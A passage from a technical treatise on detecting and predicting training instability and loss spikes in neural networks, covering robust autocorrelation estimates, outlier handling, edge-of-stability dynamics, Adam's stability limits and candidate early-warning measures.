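| Average of bounded ratios | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

All three alternatives work well, but the ratio methods are less precise when the data are clean. If the true autocorrelation is zero, the median of ratios has about 2.5 times the sampling variance of ordinary AC1, and the average of bounded ratios has about twice. The method of sums and differences is almost as precise as ordinary AC1. Montañés and Ruiz criticize it because nobody has derived its sampling distribution, which rules out a textbook significance test. This matters little for early warnings, because analysts should use surrogates anyway. *Robust estimation of the scale and of the autocovariance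 function* (2009) found that a robust estimate also stayed accurate in a simulated long-memory series with 10% outliers, while the ordinary one was clearly distorted.

Outliers that fade over several steps are harder for robust estimators to handle because they distort many neighbouring pairs in the same way. In one simulation by Montañés and Ruiz, the true lag-one autocorrelation was −0.4. Large outliers that faded by half at each step moved the ordinary estimate to 0.14. The robust estimate, which is based on sums and differences, moved to about −0.2, which has the correct sign but is only half the true size.

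In real data, outliers can either create or hide autocorrelation. Montañés and Ruiz examined daily returns on the Madrid stock exchange, which included extreme days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and after tariff announcements in April 2025. Only the ordinary method found significant autocorrelation in these returns. For quarterly US economic growth, only the robust method found significant autocorrelation over the first ten lags, and its AC1 estimate was above 0.2, compared with about 0.1 for the ordinary method.

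### Clipping and masking

An analyst can also change the outliers and then calculate variance and AC1 as usual. Clipping replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit itself. Choosing the limit is difficult because the analyst has to estimate normal fluctuations from data that contain the outliers.

*ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) shrinks a gradient during training when its norm is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the running mean. Including a spike in the running mean and standard deviation makes the method less sensitive to the next spike. With the paper's settings, a norm 10 standard deviations above the mean would raise the limit from 2.5 to about 5.2. Leaving spikes out biases both statistics low, so the method clips too much over time. As a compromise, *ZClip* updates the statistics with the reduced norm.

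Clipping a log can also suppress the growing fluctuations that the analyst wants to detect as an early warning. Suppose the fluctuations are normal with a variance of 1, and the analyst clips them at ±2.5. If the true variance quadruples and the limit stays fixed, the measured variance rises only 2.7-fold. A limit that follows the current spread avoids this if it adjusts fast enough.

Masking deletes outliers, which leaves gaps. AC1 is then nearly unbiased again if it is calculated only from pairs of values that were adjacent in the original series. But masking at a fixed limit understates growing fluctuations, as other gaps that depend on the values do, and it understates them even more than clipping does.

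Masking high-loss tokens during training changes the model as well as the log. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found that masking as few as 0.2% of tokens removed the visible spikes, but the model converged less well. Skipping the batches that triggered spikes and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next ones. They concluded that the weakness lay partly in the model's parameters or the optimizer's state. A smooth loss curve from such a run would therefore be poor evidence that training was stable.

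### A working detector for loss spikes

*K2-V2* introduced a detector for training loss that *K2-Horizon* also uses. It calculates a robust z-score,

z_t = (y_t − m_t) / (1.4826 × MAD_t)

where y_t is the loss at step t and m_t the median loss over a trailing window of about 1% of the run. MAD_t is the median distance between the losses in that window and their own rolling medians. A step counts as a spike when its score exceeds 5. In *K2-Horizon*, a spike episode ends once the score has stayed below 2 for three steps.

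An ordinary z-score, which uses the mean and standard deviation, can miss an outlier because the outlier inflates both. In the series with the faulty 60, the z-score of the 60 is only 2.5. No value among eight can score higher, however extreme it is, and no value can reach a threshold of 5 in a window of fewer than 27 values. The robust score of the 60, calculated from all eight numbers, is 25.

A threshold of 5 rarely flags ordinary noise. If the fluctuations were normal and independent, a run of 1.1 million steps would produce about 0.3 false flags on average. But the threshold misses moderate outliers. Most of the smallest ones in the simulations by Liu and colleagues would fall below it, and those alone reduce AC1 from 0.14 to about 0.08. The score also flags only upward jumps, so an analyst cleaning a log should use its absolute value to catch drops too, such as a loss that the software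 wrongly recorded as zero.

The detector adapts slowly, which helps with early warnings. If fluctuations grow gradually over many windows, the MAD grows with them, and the detector leaves the growth in the log. The detector also keeps working during a long spike, because extreme values have little effect on the median until they fill half the window. In a run of 1.1 million steps, the window covers 11,000 steps, so even a spike of several thousand steps would stand out from the baseline.

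### Noise to remove or the event itself

A detector finds unusual values but can't determine whether they are faults. Engineers mostly judge spikes in training runs by how long they last. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a large language model called Ling, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and barely affect the model, from wide ones, which can push benchmark results close to random guessing. *K2-V2* likewise advises intervening "based on spike width, not just height", because every restart uses computing time.

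The monitors for both K2 families do this by requiring every loss in a recent window to exceed a floor and at least one to exceed a higher limit. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the window was ten steps, the floor 0.97 and the limit 1.2. The one-step spike to 1.07 met neither condition, while the spike that stayed above 2 for 151 steps met both. These thresholds suit only one range of losses. The loss still averaged 0.98 at the end of the second phase of training, so normal values would often have exceeded the floor.

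How long an anomaly lasts is a good sign of whether a run needs help, but it doesn't reliably show whether a value belongs in the analysis. A one-step spike may be a real response to an odd minibatch, and a broken sensor or a faulty evaluation script can produce wrong values for weeks. Evidence from outside the series is more reliable. For example, an engineer can confirm that a high loss was logged correctly by reloading the checkpoint, recomputing the loss on the same minibatch, and getting the same high value.

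Analysts should mask confirmed measurement faults in the log, since they contain no information about the system. A real shock is more useful, because analysts can measure the recovery rate directly from the values that follow it. If a deviation shrinks from 10 to 8, 6.4 and 5.1, each value is about 0.8 times the last, which corresponds to an AC1 of 0.8. If later shocks of similar size take longer to fade, recovery is slowing. Analysts can mask these episodes when calculating variance and AC1, and measure the recoveries separately. Very large shocks may behave differently, because the AR(1) approximation holds only near the equilibrium.

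Sometimes the shock alone causes the shift. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* gives the example of an invasive species arriving. Removing the shock from the record would hide the cause of the shift, and keeping it inside the last window could create a false warning.

For capability scores and incident counts, the first values of an abrupt shift look like outliers. A score of zero from a crashed evaluation and the first high score after grokking both lie far from the trailing median, and only later values show that the high score began a new level. A rule that automatically deletes such values would therefore remove the start of the shift. A live monitor should keep them, mark them as unconfirmed and show the indicators with and without them.

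When an analyst tests past runs, the series has to end before the event. For the long spike in the *K2-Horizon* log, the last usable step is 84,113, because the loss began to climb at the next one. If a window included even a few steps of the climb, variance and probably AC1 would rise sharply, and the analyst could mistake the spike for a warning of it. As with gap filling, the analyst should apply the same cleaning rule to the surrogates and to runs without a spike.

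## How gradient descent shapes the fluctuations of a training run

Once an analyst has dealt with gaps and outliers, most of the fluctuation left in a loss log comes from the training algorithm and the random choice of minibatches. Near a minimum of the loss, gradient descent is an AR(1) process whose coefficient depends only on the learning rate and the curvature (how steeply the loss rises around the minimum). We can therefore calculate how variance and AC1 should change as a run becomes unstable. Unlike in the standard theory, AC1 can approach −1 instead of +1, and a healthy run can spend most of its time right next to the point of instability.

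### One step of gradient descent

Take a single direction in the space of parameters, and let x be the deviation from the minimum along it. Close to the minimum, the loss rises by ½λx², where λ is the curvature. (In the earlier formulas λ was negative for a stable system, whereas the curvature of a stable valley is positive.) The gradient, or slope, is λx, and each step subtracts η times the gradient, where η is the learning rate. With the exact gradient, a step would turn x into (1 − ηλ)x. A minibatch gives only an estimate of the gradient, with a random error ξ of variance s², so

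x_{t+1} = (1 − ηλ)x_t − ηξ_t

This is an AR(1) process with a = 1 − ηλ and shocks of variance η²s². Dividing the variance of the shocks by 1 − a² gives the variance of x:

V = ηs² / (λ(2 − ηλ))

Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020) derive the same result for many parameters at once in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*. An older theory treats training as continuous motion and gives a variance of ηs²/(2λ), which is accurate only for small steps. The table shows the exact values for η = 0.1 and s = 1.

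| Curvature λ | AC1 | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.503 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.053 |
| 19.9 | −0.99 | 0.503 |

At a curvature of 10, each step would land exactly on the minimum if there were no noise, so the process has no memory. At lower curvatures, a step covers only part of the distance. At higher curvatures, it overshoots the minimum, which makes AC1 negative. At a curvature of 20, the overshoot is as large as the original deviation, and above this limit, which in general is λ = 2/η, it grows with every step. At λ = 19, the older theory gives a variance of 0.0026, a twentieth of the true value.

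### Two routes to instability

A direction can lose stability by flattening, as in the standard theory, in which case λ falls towards zero and AC1 rises towards +1. It can also lose stability by stiffening, which means λ rises towards 2/η and AC1 falls towards −1. The variance grows in both cases because it depends on a².

In the second case, AC1 falls steadily from 0.9 to −0.9 as the curvature rises from 1 to 19. Kendall's τ would be −1, so a monitor that looks only for rising AC1 would interpret the trend backwards. The logging interval can also change the sign of AC1. An AC1 of −0.99 per step becomes +0.90 if the log keeps only every tenth step, so a stiffening direction would look like a flattening one.

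The rise in variance along a flattening direction also depends on the noise staying constant. In minibatch training, the noise tends to be larger in steeper directions. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda also treat the case where its variance is proportional to the curvature, s² = cλ, an approximation that they call crude but common. The formula then becomes

V = ηc / (2 − ηλ)

With c = 0.1, the variance is still 0.010 at a curvature of 10, but it falls to 0.005 at a curvature of 1 and rises to 0.1 at a curvature of 19. AC1 is the same as before. An analyst who waits for both indicators to rise would miss the flattening direction because its variance falls.

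Variance can also grow without limit while AC1 stays at zero. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that curvature differs between minibatches, which can make training unstable even where the average step is stable. Suppose the average curvature is 10, so that AC1 is zero. If the curvature varies between minibatches with a standard deviation of 9, the variance of x rises from 0.010 to 0.053. With a standard deviation of 10 or more, the variance grows without limit.

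### Why training stays near the limit

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained networks using the whole dataset at every step, which removes minibatch noise. The largest curvature of the loss rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered there. The loss kept falling, though not at every step. They called this the edge of stability.

Damian and colleagues later explained the hovering by a feedback between two variables, which Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, set out in stages. One variable is the deviation x in the steepest direction, and the other is the curvature λ in that direction:

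x_{t+1} = (1 − ηλ_t)x_t

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(α − ½βx_t²)

Here α measures how strongly ordinary training raises the curvature, and β measures how strongly swings in x lower it. Swings lower the curvature because a valley's steepness varies along its length, and a wide swing across the valley pushes the parameters towards a less steep part.

With η = 0.1, α = 1 and β = 2, the curvature climbs by about 0.1 per step while x is small and eventually passes the stability limit of 20. The swings in x then grow, by 10% per step at a curvature of 21. Once they are larger than 1, the curvature starts to fall, and when it drops below 20 the swings shrink again. The curvature therefore cycles around the limit, and the swings stay bounded.

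This feedback keeps AC1 in the steepest direction near −1. It also fixes the variance, because the curvature can be steady on average only if x² averages 2α/β. Neither value is a sign of approaching collapse, because a run can keep both for a long time while it learns.

Liao and colleagues added minibatch noise to this picture. The noise makes the swings larger, so the curvature settles below 2/η by about

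ηβs² / (4α)

With the same numbers and s² = 1, this gap is only 0.05. With s² = 20 it is 1, so the curvature settles at about 19 and AC1 at about −0.9. Halving the batch size doubles the variance of the noise, which doubles the gap. Measurements on small image classifiers agreed with the formula. The average of x² is still 2α/β, so in this model more noise changes AC1 but not the variance, whereas in an ordinary AR(1) process it changes the variance but not AC1.

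Noise also makes the loss jitter when no direction is close to instability. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) separates the two kinds of oscillation using batch sharpness, the curvature of a minibatch's own loss along that minibatch's gradient, averaged over minibatches. In the paper's experiments with small image classifiers, batch sharpness settled at 2/η for every batch size, while the largest curvature of the full loss settled lower.

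They also tested how runs responded to a higher learning rate or a smaller batch. Oscillations caused by noise grew somewhat and settled again, while those caused by curvature threw the parameters out of the valley, and the loss surged before training recovered. The surges happened only if batch sharpness had already reached 2/η. This test needs a copy of the run, but it detects instability much more directly than a trend in a log does.

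### Measurements in transformers

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured the edge of stability in a single-block transformer small enough to examine in full. The model learned to predict sequences of 12 symbols, using the whole dataset at every step. Farid trained it at 56 learning rates η between 0.02 and 4, with three random seeds. In the 144 runs that did not diverge, the largest curvature ended a median of 7% above 2/η, and no run settled at a fixed point.

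A closer look at 26 of the runs showed that the two-variable model is too simple. Between two and six directions had curvatures above the limit at the same time, and the largest curvature was typically 11% above it. In a valley of fixed shape, a deviation in the steepest direction would have grown more than fiftyfold within 20 steps. But the loss stayed bounded, and the steepest direction changed almost completely from one step to the next. Farid does not explain why training remains bounded when several directions exceed the limit.

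The curvature along the model's steps was within 0.2% of 2/η. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) shows that any long training run must come close to this value. A step of length d changes the loss by ½d²(r − 2/η), where r is an average of the curvature along the step. These changes add up to the total change in the loss over the run. So if the model keeps taking sizeable steps while its loss changes little, the average of r, weighted by d², must be close to 2/η.

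Larger models often train at the edge too. Cai and colleagues examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the real loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected it for negative curvature and simulated training on it at several learning rates. At many checkpoints, the simulation stayed bounded at the actual learning rate but diverged at a slightly higher one. This behavior disappeared when batches were small or the learning rate had fallen far enough, so someone monitoring a run cannot assume either way whether it is at the edge.

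### From the parameters to the logged loss

Developers rarely log a parameter's deviation, x. They log the loss, which contains x², so deviations of 0.3 and −0.3 have the same effect. If x is normally distributed and has an AC1 of a, then x² has an AC1 of a². A parameter with an AC1 of either 0.9 or −0.9 therefore gives a loss with an AC1 of 0.81.

Both routes to instability now raise AC1, but the variance of the loss, ½(λV)², levels off in a flattening direction. There, λ shrinks as V grows, and their product approaches ηs²/2. The parameters wander farther, but the loss surface is so flat that this movement hardly changes the loss. The table continues the example with constant noise.

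| Curvature λ | AC1 of the parameter | AC1 of the loss | Variance of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.0013 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.0050 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 19.9 | −0.99 | 0.98 | 50 |

The logged loss also sums contributions from many directions. Suppose 1,000 directions each have a curvature of 10, so together they contribute a variance of 5 with no autocorrelation. If one more direction stiffens to a curvature of 19, the AC1 of the total is only 0.07. At 19.9, that direction accounts for most of the variance and AC1 reaches 0.89, but by then the curvature is within 0.5% of the limit. A flattening direction has almost no effect on the total's AC1, raising it to only about 0.0002 even at a curvature of 0.1.

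Minibatch noise dilutes the signal further. If this noise is independent from step to step and the model's own fluctuations supply a fraction f of the total variance, then

AC1 of the logged loss = f × a²

With f = 10%, an AC1 of 0.81 becomes 0.081, and an analyst needs about 600 values to distinguish it from zero at two standard errors. With f = 1%, it becomes 0.008, and the analyst needs about 61,000 values. The 240,000-step second phase of the largest *K2-Horizon* model would contain fewer than four separate windows of that length.

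A developer could avoid most of this noise by measuring the loss on the same text after every step. This requires an extra forward pass each time, in which the model makes predictions without updating its parameters.

The squaring rule has a further weakness, because it assumes a symmetric valley with the swings centred on the minimum. If the centre lies a distance m away, the loss also contains a term proportional to x, which keeps the sign:

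AC1 of the loss = (m²a + ½Va²) / (m² + ½V)

If *a* is −0.9 and m is one standard deviation of x, the AC1 of the loss is −0.33 instead of +0.81. A lopsided valley can also make the AC1 negative.

Farid's transformer did not follow the squaring rule. The AC1 of its detrended loss was negative in all four learning-rate ranges, as these medians for the three seeds show.

| Learning rate | AC1 of the detrended loss |
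|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | −0.99 to −0.97 |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | −0.95 to −0.92 |
| 0.3 to 1 | −0.74 to −0.68 |
| 1 and above | −0.66 to −0.32 |

Detrending explains little of this, since subtracting a nine-step running mean from white noise gives an AC1 of only −0.14. In this experiment, AC1 was near −1 at low learning rates, where the loss alternated almost perfectly between rising and falling. At higher learning rates, closer to where training diverged, the oscillation was irregular and AC1 was closer to zero. However, the table compares separate runs, so it doesn't show how AC1 changes within one run as it becomes unstable.

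### Momentum and Adam

Most training uses momentum, which adds a fraction μ of the previous update to the current one. The deviation then depends on its last two values, and its AC1 becomes

AC1 = 1 − ηλ / (1 + μ)

With momentum μ, the stability limit on curvature rises from 2/η to 2(1 + μ)/η, where η is the learning rate. For η = 0.1 and μ = 0.9, the limit is 38 instead of 20, and the lag-one autocorrelation (AC1) at a curvature of 19 is zero instead of −0.9.

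With momentum, AC1 also stops being a reliable measure of how fast a deviation recovers. For almost any curvature between 0 and 38, a deviation oscillates and shrinks by about 5% per step, a rate that depends on μ but not on the curvature. As the curvature rises from 1 to 37, AC1 falls from 0.95 to −0.95, yet recovery is no slower. Recovery slows only when the curvature is within 0.1% of the upper limit or below about 0.03. A direction whose curvature is rising therefore shows almost no critical slowing down before it becomes unstable.

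The upper limit depends on the batch size. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that in small image classifiers batch sharpness settled near 2(1 + μ)/η for large batches (38 in the example) but near 2(1 − μ)/η for small ones (2 in the example). The largest curvature of the full loss is even lower in small-batch training, so AC1 in the steepest direction would be about 0.9 or higher at the edge. With large batches it would be close to −1. No single AC1 threshold works for both, and many practical runs fall in between.

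Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, combines momentum with a separate step size for each parameter, which it adjusts to the typical size of that parameter's gradient. What matters for stability is the curvature after this rescaling. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, give the limit as

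(2/η − γ) × (1 + μ) / (1 − μ)

where γ is the strength of weight decay, a steady pull of the parameters towards zero. With μ = 0.9, η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, the limit is about 38,000, and weight decay changes it by only 0.005%.

Under Adam, parameter variance may also stop depending on curvature. In Liu, Ziyin and Ueda's formula for Adam, the variance depends on the learning rate and is the same in every direction. If that holds in practice, parameter variance can't be used to detect either route to instability.

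### Learning-rate schedules

A typical run raises the learning rate during a short warmup and lowers it later, which moves the limit on curvature. Kalra and colleagues found that curvature follows this limit. In small transformers trained with Adam, curvature fell during warmup, stayed near the limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose again as the rate declined. In OLMo-2, an openly released model with 7 billion parameters, curvature dropped quickly at first and then rose for the rest of training. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) also reports that early training moves from sharp regions to flatter ones.

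These movements create trends in the indicators. Suppose a run without momentum is at the edge, with η = 0.1 and a curvature of 20. Halving the learning rate makes AC1 in the steepest direction jump from −1 to 0. The curvature can then climb towards the new limit of 40, and AC1 drifts back towards −1. A monitor that treats this drift as a warning would raise an alarm after an ordinary change in the schedule. But Cai and colleagues found that some runs did not return to the edge after a large enough cut, so the drift may never happen.

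Flatter directions respond differently. At a curvature of 1, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises AC1 from 0.9 to 0.99 and cuts the variance from 0.053 to 0.005. The loss surface is unchanged, and the opposite movements of the two indicators again suggest an artefact of the change in learning rate.

### Training and the three conditions of the method

Training has an equilibrium only in some directions. Kalra and colleagues compare the loss surface to a river valley. The parameters fluctuate around an equilibrium across the valley, because its steep sides pull them back towards the bottom, but they keep drifting slowly downhill along the river.

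Cai and colleagues found that the loss curved downwards in some directions throughout language-model training, though after warmup this negative curvature was at most a tenth as large as the largest positive curvature. With η = 0.1 and a curvature of −0.5, the AR(1) coefficient is 1.05, so under the AR(1) formula deviations grow by 5% per step indefinitely. Real training remained stable because the quadratic approximation holds only near the current parameters. Still, these models were not at a minimum, and the formula cannot describe all their directions at once.

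Whether training approaches instability slowly enough for the formulas to apply also depends on the direction. In steep directions, deviations fade within a few steps, while the curvature usually changes much more slowly. The curvature in these directions does approach a limit slowly, but feedback at the edge usually pushes the curvature back down. In a direction with a curvature of 0.00001 and a learning rate of 0.1, half of a deviation would remain after about 690,000 steps, which is longer than the main training phase of the largest K2-Horizon model. Fluctuations in such a direction never settle into the steady pattern that the formulas assume.

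The third condition, consistent fluctuations, fails whenever the schedule changes. Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, treat the learning rate divided by the batch size as a temperature that sets the strength of the fluctuations. Halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size therefore acts like cooling the system. In most of the runs Cai and colleagues studied, the learning rate was constant for 76% of training, which leaves a long stretch for analysis. OLMo-2's learning rate fell continuously after the first 2,000 steps of its main training phase, leaving no such stretch.

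A developer can estimate curvature without relying on fluctuations. Kalra and colleagues do this by testing how far the model can move along its current update before the loss rises, which takes five or six forward passes. Runs normally reach this limit, so the useful warning would be a run going far beyond it. Cai and colleagues tried a peak learning rate of 0.04, about ten times the rate at which their simulations became unstable. Training continued, but runs with such high rates ended with a worse loss.

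## Whether loss spikes can be seen coming

Training can stay at the stability limit for most of a run, so reaching the limit does not mean that a loss spike is near. Whether a spike can be predicted in some other way depends on its cause. A log might show a warning if something inside the model drifts for thousands of steps beforehand, but the earlier entries contain no trace of a spike caused by one unusual batch of text. There is evidence for both slow drifts and sudden triggers, and no single cause explains every spike.

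### Causes that build up over many steps

One explanation for loss spikes is that the curvature rises above the limit for stable training. Li, Xu and Zhang, in *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks*, describe regions where the loss surface becomes sharper as the loss falls, so further progress makes training unstable. The curvature may rise slowly, but the instability grows fast once it starts. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 21, a deviation in the steepest direction grows by 10% per step and becomes a hundred times larger in about 48 steps. The rise in loss is proportional to the square of the deviation, so it stays below 1% of its final height until the last 24 steps.

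Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, show that spikes don't require rising curvature. They ran Adam on the function ½θ², whose curvature is always 1. The loss fell steadily and then shot up.

The cause is the way Adam sets its step sizes. It divides each update by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient g:

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²

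As training progresses and gradients shrink, v shrinks too, and the effective learning rate η/√v grows. In these runs the spike began whenever that rate reached about 38, which is Adam's stability limit for a momentum of 0.9 and a curvature of 1. The gradients then start to grow, but when β₂ is close to 1, v consists mostly of old values, so it is slow to rise and shorten the steps again. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the rate crossed the limit at epoch 782, and v kept falling until epoch 845 although the gradients were rising. With β₂ = 0.5 and less momentum, v rose at once, and the loss oscillated without spiking.

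β₂ also limits how fast this drift can happen, because each step multiplies √v by at least √β₂. At the common default of 0.999, √v takes at least 1,386 steps to halve, which doubles the effective learning rate. At 0.95, the value used for all the K2-Horizon models, it can halve in 27 steps. Bai and colleagues found that lowering β₂ made spikes rarer in a language model with 187 million parameters. Lowering β₂ may therefore make spikes of this kind rarer but also shorten the warning before them.

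A slower drift comes from weight decay. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. Halving all the weights just before such a layer leaves the model's output the same, but it quadruples the curvature with respect to those weights, because a step of a given length now changes them twice as much in relative terms. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, derive the smallest weight norm (the overall size of these weights) at which training remains stable:

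smallest stable norm = √(ηρ/2)

Here ρ is the curvature times the squared norm of the weights, and this product stays constant as the weights shrink. With η = 0.1, a norm of 2 and a curvature of 10, ρ is 40 and the smallest stable norm is 1.41. At that norm the curvature is 20, the usual limit of 2/η.

In a 187-million-parameter language model, stronger weight decay led to more frequent spikes, and switching it off for one type of layer made them rarer. Weight decay of 0.5 at that model's peak learning rate would halve the weights in about 1,400 steps if nothing opposed it. At the settings of the largest K2-Horizon model, halving them would take about 68,000 steps. Gradient updates push the norm back up, so the weights actually shrink more slowly than this. If this shrinkage causes a spike, there should be plenty of time to detect it in advance, provided that someone records the norm of each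 layer.

Rounding errors can also build up when a language model's logits drift. Logits are the scores the model gives to every token in its vocabulary, which it then converts into probabilities. In exact arithmetic, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but most training uses a 16-bit number format that is coarse for large values. If the logits 0.1 and 0.2 both drift upwards by 100, the format rounds both to 100 and the difference between them disappears.

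Chen and colleagues link this loss of precision to "time-bomb spikes", in which a run appears normal for most of training and then deteriorates permanently. They trained models with 28 million parameters at a high learning rate and varied only the precision of the final layer. The runs with the lowest precision failed first, mixed-precision runs failed later, and 32-bit runs stayed stable with all five random seeds. The rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. The overall size of the logits would have been a worse warning sign, because it also grew in the 32-bit runs that never failed. Most spikes in the largest K2-Horizon model passed within a few steps, so this slow, permanent failure probably explains few of them.

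### Unusual batches and vulnerable models

The data in a batch contributes to loss spikes but rarely seems to cause them alone. Google avoided spikes while training its PaLM language model by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping the batches around each spike. But when it trained on those same batches from a different checkpoint, no spike occurred.

*Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (Tian and Paquette, 2026) compared two language-model runs that received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting parameters. The ordinary ups and downs of the loss matched, but the spikes came at different steps.

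The *K2-Horizon* models support this. The models with 3.7 and 36 billion parameters trained on identical batches at every step, but the smaller one had 225 spike episodes on its accepted trajectory and the larger one had 30. In another pair trained on identical batches, the 7-billion-parameter model had 403 episodes and the 32-billion-parameter model had 100. If batches alone caused spikes, the counts within each pair should be similar.

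We can also use the public logs to check whether paired models spike at the same steps. Counting a match whenever a spike begins within five steps of one in the partner model, we would expect only 0.07 matches among the 30 spikes and 0.4 among the 100 if the spikes were unrelated and evenly scattered. Even a handful of matches would suggest that certain batches trigger spikes.

Random data can produce loss spikes even in a model as simple as linear regression, where the curvature never changes. Tian and Paquette found that the loss spiked at random when the data were heavy-tailed and the learning rate was close to the point of divergence. With less heavy-tailed data, the loss diverged without spiking first. For such a model, a monitor might detect that spikes have become likely, but it could not predict the step at which one would occur. Tian and Paquette also simulated the next steps of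 individual layers of a language model, starting from a checkpoint, and correctly predicted that its loss would spike.

A purely sudden trigger gives no advance warning. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026), researchers deliberately disturbed training and measured how well the gradients of different minibatches agreed. The agreement collapsed immediately after each disturbance. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks the loss on a separate set of examples. In tests with 20 random seeds, it detected artificially enlarged gradients earlier than a monitor of the training loss would and gave no false positives during normal training. Such fast detection helps limit the damage, but it happens only after the trigger.

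A recurring spike in the largest K2-Horizon model suggests how a trigger and a weakness might combine. Replays from the checkpoint at step 199,500 kept spiking near step 199,540 until engineers went back to step 196,000. The retrained model passed this point without trouble, and so did four later resumes from step 199,500.

If the replays used the same batches, those batches alone were not enough to cause the spike, because the model retrained from step 196,000 processed them without one. The original checkpoint at step 199,500 probably had a weakness that the retrained model lacked. A particular batch could still have set off the spike at the same step each time, but so could an instability that grows at the same rate from the same checkpoint and becomes visible after about forty steps, whatever the data. Engineers could distinguish between these explanations by resuming from the original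 checkpoint with the batches in a different order.

Either way, the weakness was probably present about forty steps before the loss jumped. Measuring the right quantity at step 199,500 might have revealed it.

### What the gradient norm showed

The K2-Horizon team tested whether the gradient norm, which most developers already log, gives this kind of warning. They modelled the probability that a spike begins at a given step, using the gradient norm over the preceding steps. Because spikes tend to cluster and to follow restarts, they also included the time since the last spike or restart and the number of recent spikes.

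Only the last ten steps before a spike carried a clear signal. Each standard deviation of elevation in the log gradient norm over those steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase of training and by 1.8 in the second. Elevation 11 to 100 steps before a spike added no measurable predictive power in either phase. The team does not count even the ten-step signal as an independent warning, because the rise may already be part of the spike. This is plausible because most of the visible growth in the calculation for a curvature of 21 also came in the last few steps.

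The signal would also make a poor alarm. The accepted trajectory of the first phase has 83 spike episodes in 210,000 steps, or about one per 2,500 steps. An elevation of three standard deviations multiplies the odds by 1.9³, or about 7, which raises the chance of a spike within the next ten steps to roughly 3%. Including the episodes on erased branches would raise that chance to 8% at most, so over 90% of such alarms would be false.

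This test rules out a strong early signal in the gradient norm of the whole model, but individual layers might still show one. In the 187-million-parameter model that Bai and colleagues trained, the gradients of certain layers became unusually small before a spike, as their explanation predicts. A drop in a few layers might barely change the whole-model norm. The test also did not cover the variance or AC1 of the loss.

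### Measures taken inside the model

Bai and colleagues propose a more specific measure, the curvature along the gradient. When this curvature exceeds 2/η, the next step of gradient descent should raise the loss. This makes the measure accurate but leaves almost no lead time.

The largest curvature in any direction crosses the limit before the curvature along the gradient does, because the gradient first has to turn towards the direction of largest curvature. In one small network, the largest curvature crossed the limit at epoch 179 and the curvature along the gradient crossed it at epoch 184, when the spike began. But the earlier signal is less reliable. In another small network trained with Adam, the largest curvature exceeded the limit at ten points and only seven spikes occurred, all when the curvature along the gradient was also above the limit.

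Minibatch noise makes both measures fluctuate. For a language model with about 10 million parameters, Bai and colleagues therefore took the lowest of the previous, current and next values. This version matched all seven spikes in the run, but it uses the next value, so a live monitor could calculate it only one step late. These curvature measurements also become computationally demanding above about 200 million parameters.

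Weight norms are similarly hard to use as a live warning. After filtering out brief crossings, which often cause no spike, Li, Zhou and Xu found that spikes in small networks coincided with periods when the norm stayed below its boundary. But someone monitoring a live run cannot tell, when a crossing begins, whether it will last. Li, Zhou and Xu report neither lead times nor a false-alarm rate.

Spectral Alignment, introduced by Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, gives much longer lead times. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, which amplifies one direction of input most. Spectral Alignment is the cosine of the angle between an input and that direction. In a healthy layer it is positive for some inputs and negative for others, with an average near zero. If nearly all inputs fall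 on the same side, the layer no longer distinguishes between them. Qiu and colleagues argue that further training then keeps enlarging the weights until the loss explodes.

They tested this on two failures. One was a known fault that occurs when GPT-2, a small language model, runs with low-precision arithmetic. The other occurred in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, which they trained at five times the learning rate of a stable run. In both, they treated an average alignment of about −0.2 as a clear collapse.

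| Measure | Model | Signal | Failure | Lead time | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest curvature | Small network, Adam | Epoch 179 | Epoch 184 | 5 epochs | Ten crossings for seven spikes in another network |
| Curvature along the gradient | Small network, Adam | Epoch 184 | Epoch 184 | None | No crossings without a spike in that other network |
| Spectral Alignment | GPT-2, low precision | Step 6,671 | About step 11,000 | About 4,300 steps | No collapse in one stable run |
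| Largest amplification by the weights | GPT-2, low precision | About step 8,000 | About step 11,000 | About 3,000 steps | Hard to judge without a stable run to compare |
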